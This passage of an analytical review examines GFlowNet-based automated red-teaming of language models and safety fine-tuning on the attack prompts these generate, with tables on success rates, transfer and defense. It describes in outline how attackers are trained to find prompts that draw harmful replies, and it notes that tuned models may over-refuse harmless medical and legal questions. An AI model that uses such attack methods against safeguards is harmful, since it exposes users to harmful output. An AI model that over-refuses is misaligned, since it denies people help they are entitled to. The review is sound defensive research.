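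If a batch of three prompts has d values of 1, 2 and 6, the variance is 14/3 and the average pairwise loss is 28/3, twice the variance. The batch-average form of trajectory balance minimizes Var(d), so the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the pairwise loss has no consistent advantage on its own. It found 108 distinct attacks and had a success rate of 83 percent, compared with 106 attacks and 91 percent for the batch average. The gap in success rates is presumably due to chance, since the losses are equivalent.

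The pairwise form allows Kwon and colleagues to prune comparisons where the difference in reward may be noise. They ignore any pair of prompts whose rewards differ by less than a set factor, about 1.65 at their main setting. Both prompts still count in other pairs, and the ideal attacker stays the same as long as a chain of remaining comparisons links every prompt to every other. Pruning raised the number of distinct attacks from 108 to 121 and the success rate from 83 to 92 percent. This is weak evidence, because the finished method's count of distinct attacks ranges from 107 to 134 across the paper.

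The remaining change is that Kwon and colleagues replace the naturalness factor p_ref in the reward with a threshold on the average log-probability of the prompt's seven least likely tokens. A prompt below the threshold gets almost no reward, and above it naturalness has no effect. The next table gives the number of distinct attacks for each combination of reward and loss, without pruning.

| Reward | Trajectory balance with learned Z | Pairwise loss |
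|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity times p_ref | 14 | 20 |
| Toxicity, with a cutoff on the whole prompt's log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Toxicity, with a cutoff on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Without a naturalness term, both attackers drifted into gibberish that the classifier rated slightly toxic. Replacing p_ref with the new cutoff raised the count nearly fivefold, and changing the loss then raised it by about another 60 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, although the paper's title emphasizes the loss. With a learned Z, a plain cutoff on the whole prompt did almost as well as the new one. Lee and colleagues already use such a cutoff in their smoothing step, so the full two-stage method may provide much of the same benefit.

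Other experiments also suggest that learning Z causes trouble. Kwon and colleagues trained models to assemble molecules from ten fragments. Trajectory balance failed to converge when the learned constant started at 0 and worked only when it started at 10. The pairwise loss, which has no such constant, converged faster.

### Newer targets

Kwon and colleagues also tested their prompts on four models that the attackers had not trained against. For Stable-GFlowNet, they report success rates of 0.18 percent on Qwen3-4B and 0.51 percent on gpt-oss-20b, but these must be fractions. They count 90 distinct successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b, and 0.51 percent of the 1,024 prompts would be only about five. The table converts the figures for those two models to percentages and gives the number of distinct attacks in parentheses.

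| Attacker | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 3% (24) | 3% (30) | under 1% (4) | 9% (78) |
| Older GFlowNet | 11% (3) | 32% (6) | 3% (3) | 31% (6) |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 3% (31) | 5% (46) | 2% (16) | 3% (32) |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 15% (35) | 15% (52) | 18% (37) | 51% (90) |

Stable-GFlowNet found the most distinct attacks on every model, but its lead is much smaller than on the original target. On gpt-oss-20b, it succeeded more than five times as often as simple prompting with examples but found only 12 more distinct attacks, a difference well within the variation between trials. The older GFlowNet's 32 percent success rate on Llama-3.2-3B has a standard deviation of 32 points, as one would expect from an attacker with so few different prompts.

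Researchers at the telecom company Turkcell and Yıldız Technical University have independently applied the two-stage method to Gemma 3 4B. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 attacker on known attacks, after which it succeeded 8 percent of the time. The GFlowNet and smoothing stages raised this to 79 percent, and the average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54. They did not compare the method with another way of training the attacker. Their English prompts worked about as well on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, but their Turkish prompts did much worse. They suggest that the Turkish prompts transferred badly because they were less varied. But they compared only two languages, so the reason could equally be that the larger model has better defenses in Turkish.

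No published study appears to have tested a GFlowNet attacker on a model released in 2026. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) comes close, with targets that include GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. Its method rewards attackers for covering specified combinations of harm category and attack style. Across its targets, the method covered about 28 percent more of these combinations than earlier methods, including the GFlowNet.

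Studies of other attackers suggest that old prompts are much less effective on newer models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI attacker trained by self-play, whose attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used an evolutionary search to collect attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma, the latest from 2026. The attacks drew harmful replies 12 to 34 percent of the time from the model they evolved against, but only 1.4 to 7.9 percent from other generations. On Gemma 4, attacks from earlier generations succeeded at most 2.8 percent of the time.

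These rates are far below the 62 to 77 percent that Lee and colleagues found between Gemma models, but Lee's Gemma models all belong to the first generation or its 1.1 update. The attacks also differ, since many of Mitra's disguise a request with role-play or a text encoding, while most of Lee's are plain English requests.

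## Whether the attacks make models safer

Lee and colleagues tested whether their attack prompts could make Gemma-2b-it safer. They sampled 1,024 prompts from each of their six attackers and had Gemma write a refusal to each one by adding an instruction to refuse. They then fine-tuned six copies of Gemma, each on one attacker's prompts and the matching refusals. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested every tuned copy on prompts from every attacker and used Llama Guard to score the replies.

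The table gives toxicity rates in percent. Each row is a copy of Gemma, and each column is an attacker.

| Tuned on prompts from | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | GPT-2 with five examples | REINFORCE | PPO with novelty | First stage only | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 3.94 | 18.31 | 98.45 | 0 | 11.57 | 85.16 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.47 | 18.50 | 0 | 0 | 11.93 | 92.27 |
| GPT-2 with five examples | 0.45 | 15.18 | 0 | 0 | 10.82 | 82.50 |
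| REINFORCE | 0.27 | 17.21 | 0 | 0 | 11.09 | 81.09 |
| PPO with novelty | 18.31 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 11.57 | 85.16 |
| First stage only | 0.45 | 17.68 | 0 | 0 | 11.13 | 88.07 |
| With smoothing | 0.02 | 1.68 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 3.75 |

Safety-tuning a copy of the model on the smoothed GFlowNet's prompts cut that attacker's success rate from 85 to 3.75 percent. The other five copies still gave harmful replies to 81 to 92 percent of that GFlowNet's prompts.

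Lee and colleagues credit the variety of the prompts, but the sets also differ in how many prompts worked. At the rates in the top row, about 870 of the smoothed attacker's 1,024 prompts would have succeeded against the original Gemma, compared with about 120 from the first stage alone. Tuning on the first-stage prompts therefore mostly trained Gemma to refuse prompts it already refused. It barely helped even against the first-stage attacker, whose success rate fell from 11.6 to 11.1 percent.

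The REINFORCE row is better evidence that variety matters. Nearly all of REINFORCE's prompts worked, but they were almost identical, and tuning on them lowered the smoothed attacker's success rate only from 85 to 81 percent. A defender evidently needs more than a large number of successful prompts. It is less clear that the defender needs a GFlowNet, because Lee and colleagues did not try tuning on an equally large set of successful prompts from a simpler source, such as the filtered output of GPT-2 prompted with five examples.

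### Robustness to other attackers

Models tuned on the GFlowNet's prompts resist other reinforcement-learning attackers, as the paper's abstract says, but so does every copy tuned on other prompts. PPO with novelty rewards never succeeded against Gemma, even before tuning, and REINFORCE's single prompt stopped working whichever set of prompts Gemma was tuned on.

Tuning on the smoothed attacker's prompts also protected the model against two other attackers. It cut the success rate of GPT-2 given five examples from 18 to 1.7 percent, and that of the first-stage GFlowNet from 12 to 0.7 percent. No other set of prompts lowered these rates nearly as much. The protection may not extend much further, though. All these attackers are versions of GPT-2 that learned from the same two collections of known attacks, and the smoothed attacker learned from prompts generated by the first-stage GFlowNet.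 The test included no attacks that hide a request in role-play or an encoding.

The row for PPO with novelty rewards is probably a mistake. Its rates for both GFlowNet attackers match the untuned model's exactly, including the standard deviations. Its first two figures also seem to be untuned rates in the wrong order, since 18.31 percent is the untuned rate for GPT-2 with five examples. The REINFORCE figure, however, is zero, while the untuned rate is 98.45 percent. The ICLR 2025 version of Lee and colleagues' paper has the same row. Tuning on prompts that all fail may well have little effect, but this row can't be used as evidence for that.

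Each of the six attackers was trained either against the original Gemma or without a target model. Someone who wanted to break the tuned model could train a new attacker against it.

### Attacking a target that keeps changing

Active Attacks makes safety-tuning the target model part of the search for attack prompts. Yun and colleagues released the method in September 2025 and published it at ICML 2026. Two of them, Minsu Kim and Yoshua Bengio, also worked on the original GFlowNet attacker.

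As before, a GFlowNet attacks a fixed target, and the algorithm saves the prompts that work. After 1,000 steps, the algorithm fine-tunes the target to refuse the saved prompts. It then resets the attacker to its initial state and empties the replay buffer, so that the old attacker's training does not carry over to the new one. A full run of 5,000 steps uses five attackers and fine-tunes the target four times between them. A smoothing step then trains a final attacker on the successful prompts from all five rounds. To test the defense, Yun and colleagues sample 1,024 prompts from this attacker and fine-tune the target on them.

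Tuning the target model changes which prompts get a high reward. Suppose one kind of prompt scores 0.9 for toxicity and another, equally natural kind scores 0.6. The reward is proportional to exp(score/0.1), so the ideal attacker writes the first kind e³, or about 20, times as often. If tuning lowers the first score to 0.05 and leaves the second unchanged, the second kind becomes e^5.5, or about 245, times as likely as the first. Training a new attacker against the tuned model therefore strongly favors the second kind, which the previous attacker wrote less often.

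The periodic tuning took 78 minutes on top of 22 hours and 34 minutes of GFlowNet training, which increased the total time by about 6 percent. Yun and colleagues also added the method to two other training algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO with novelty rewards. In both cases, the new version did better than the original when each attacked a model tuned on the other's prompts. They do not report a run that restarts the attacker without tuning the target, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from having five fresh attackers.

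### Measuring variety by kind of harm

Cosine distance can be high even when every prompt asks for the same kind of harm, so Yun and colleagues also measure variety by category. The classifier Llama Guard 2 puts each prompt into one of 11 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and hate, or into a twelfth category, "non-toxic". The measure is the fraction of all prompt pairs in which the two prompts fall into different categories.

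For a large sample, this is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories:

categorical distance = 1 − Σ qₖ²

where qₖ is the share of prompts in category k. An attacker that uses only one category scores 0, and one that divides its prompts evenly among six scores 0.83. If 90 percent of the prompts fall in one category and 10 percent in another, the score is 0.18.

By this measure, the GFlowNet's prompts were much less varied than their cosine distance suggested, even though Yun and colleagues included the smoothing step. All six examples they print from its attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct ask how to find someone's address or location. Active Attacks found prompts in six of the 11 hazard categories against the same model.

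The measure counts "non-toxic" as a category, so failed prompts can raise the score. An attacker whose output is 80 percent privacy attacks and 20 percent failures would score 0.32 despite having found only one kind of harm. The categories are also so broad that fraud, drug production and hacking all count as non-violent crimes. An attacker that found all three would score no higher than one that found only fraud.

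### Defense against known attacks

Yun and colleagues repeated the tuning experiment on four small chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Mistral families. They report the defense rate, the percentage of attack prompts that fail. The figures below are averages over the four models, with three runs on each.

| Tuned on prompts from | All six attackers | GFlowNet attacks only | Active Attacks only |
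|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 39.6 | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| Prompting with examples | 52.3 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| Fine-tuning on known attacks | 55.8 | 25.6 | 23.3 |
| REINFORCE | 81.5 | 62.9 | 45.0 |
| PPO with novelty | 82.9 | 60.8 | 51.5 |
| GFlowNet | 91.0 | 97.9 | 71.9 |
| Active Attacks | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |

The overall averages are biased toward Active Attacks because the test includes its own prompts. Without the two GFlowNet-based attackers, its lead is smaller, with a defense rate of 99.7 percent for models tuned on Active Attacks prompts and 94.1 percent for those tuned on GFlowNet prompts.

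Even this smaller lead depends on only two attackers, REINFORCE and PPO, because the untuned models already blocked about 98 percent of the attacks from the other two. Results against these repetitive attackers vary a lot between runs. When Gemma was tuned on GFlowNet prompts, its defense rate against PPO averaged 66.67 percent with a standard deviation of 47.14. Three runs would give those figures if every attack failed in two of them and succeeded in the third.

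The cross-attack test compares the two GFlowNet methods by attacking a model tuned on one method's prompts with prompts from the other. On the Qwen target, 31.28 percent of Active Attacks prompts succeeded against the model tuned on GFlowNet prompts, and 0.07 percent of GFlowNet prompts succeeded in the reverse test. Yun and colleagues describe this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the ratio is unstable because its denominator is so close to zero. It is about 40 on Gemma and undefined on Llama, where no GFlowNet prompt succeeded. The averages over all four targets, 28.1 and 0.24 percent, are a better summary. Kwon and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for Stable-GFlowNet. Its prompts succeeded 22.53 percent of the time against a model tuned on the older GFlowNet's prompts, compared with 0.03 percent in the reverse test.

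These results show that safety-tuning on the GFlowNet's prompts leaves many weaknesses unfixed, and that Active Attacks finds some of them. They don't show that the final model is nearly unbreakable, because none of the six attackers was trained against it. Active Attacks itself relies on new attackers finding weaknesses in a target that has just been tuned.

### Reusing the prompts on other models

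A developer could save time by attacking a small model and using the prompts to tune larger ones. Yun and colleagues used each method to collect 1,024 prompts against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and tuned nine other models with them. They tested those models on a mixture of prompts from all the attackers. The table gives defense rates in percent for three of the six sets of tuning prompts.

| Model tuned | Prompting with examples | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
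|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 | 64.7 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 61.9 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.1 | 71.0 | 97.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3 | 56.2 | 98.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.8 | 70.5 | 99.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84.6 | 85.8 | 98.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.4 | 91.0 | 99.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.9 | 88.7 | 99.4 |

The GFlowNet's prompts did worse than those from simple prompting on five of the nine models, though two of the gaps were about a point or less. The two sets' averages over all nine models were nearly equal, at 77 and 75 percent. This is a poor result for the GFlowNet, whose prompts had transferred well as attacks. Yun and colleagues give no rates for the models before tuning, so either set may have helped very little.

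With the Active Attacks prompts, every model scored at least 97 percent. Here too the test includes the method's own attacks. If each of the six attackers supplied an equal share of the test prompts, about 17 percent came from Active Attacks, so these can account for at most 17 points of any gap. The lead over the GFlowNet is 27 to 43 points on the three Qwen models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.3-70B, so most of those models must also have become better at resisting other attackers. On the three Gemma models, the lead is 8 to 13 points, and the method's own attacks could account for all of it.

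### Capabilities and refusal of harmless requests

A model can block every attack by refusing every request, so a defense rate means little without evidence that the model is still useful. Both groups ran the same six capability benchmarks before and after tuning models on the prompts their own method generated. Scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | Gemma-2b-it, before | After GFlowNet tuning | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, before | After Active Attacks tuning |
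|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 40.4 | 39.3 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 56.0 | 55.8 | 37.7 | 39.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47.7 | 48.2 | 24.1 | 27.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 36.1 | 35.8 | 43.2 | 43.6 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 53.8 | 54.2 | 52.5 | 51.9 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 9.9 | 11.5 |

The safety tuning seems to have left general knowledge and reasoning intact. No score fell by more than about a point, though Gemma's mathematics score was already too low to fall much.

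None of these benchmarks measures over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A model could start refusing many more of these requests without scoring lower, and neither group reports testing for this.

There is good reason to suspect that the tuned models refuse some harmless requests. Both groups tuned their models only on refusals, without including harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Some of the attack prompts were also harmless. The examples Yun and colleagues print include a question about the standard treatment for tetanus, a request to research Spain's assault laws, and a request for a strategy to keep other people off one's own network. Llama Guard 2 labeled all three "specialized advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial advice. A model tuned on such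 examples may learn to refuse ordinary medical and legal questions.

Over-refusal would also distort the comparisons between attackers. If tuning on an attacker's prompts made a model refuse more requests of every kind, it would raise the model's defense rate, improve its results in cross-attack tests and make the prompts appear to transfer well to other models. After tuning on Active Attacks prompts, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct blocked 100 percent of the prompts from all six attackers in all three runs, the same score that a model that refused everything would get.
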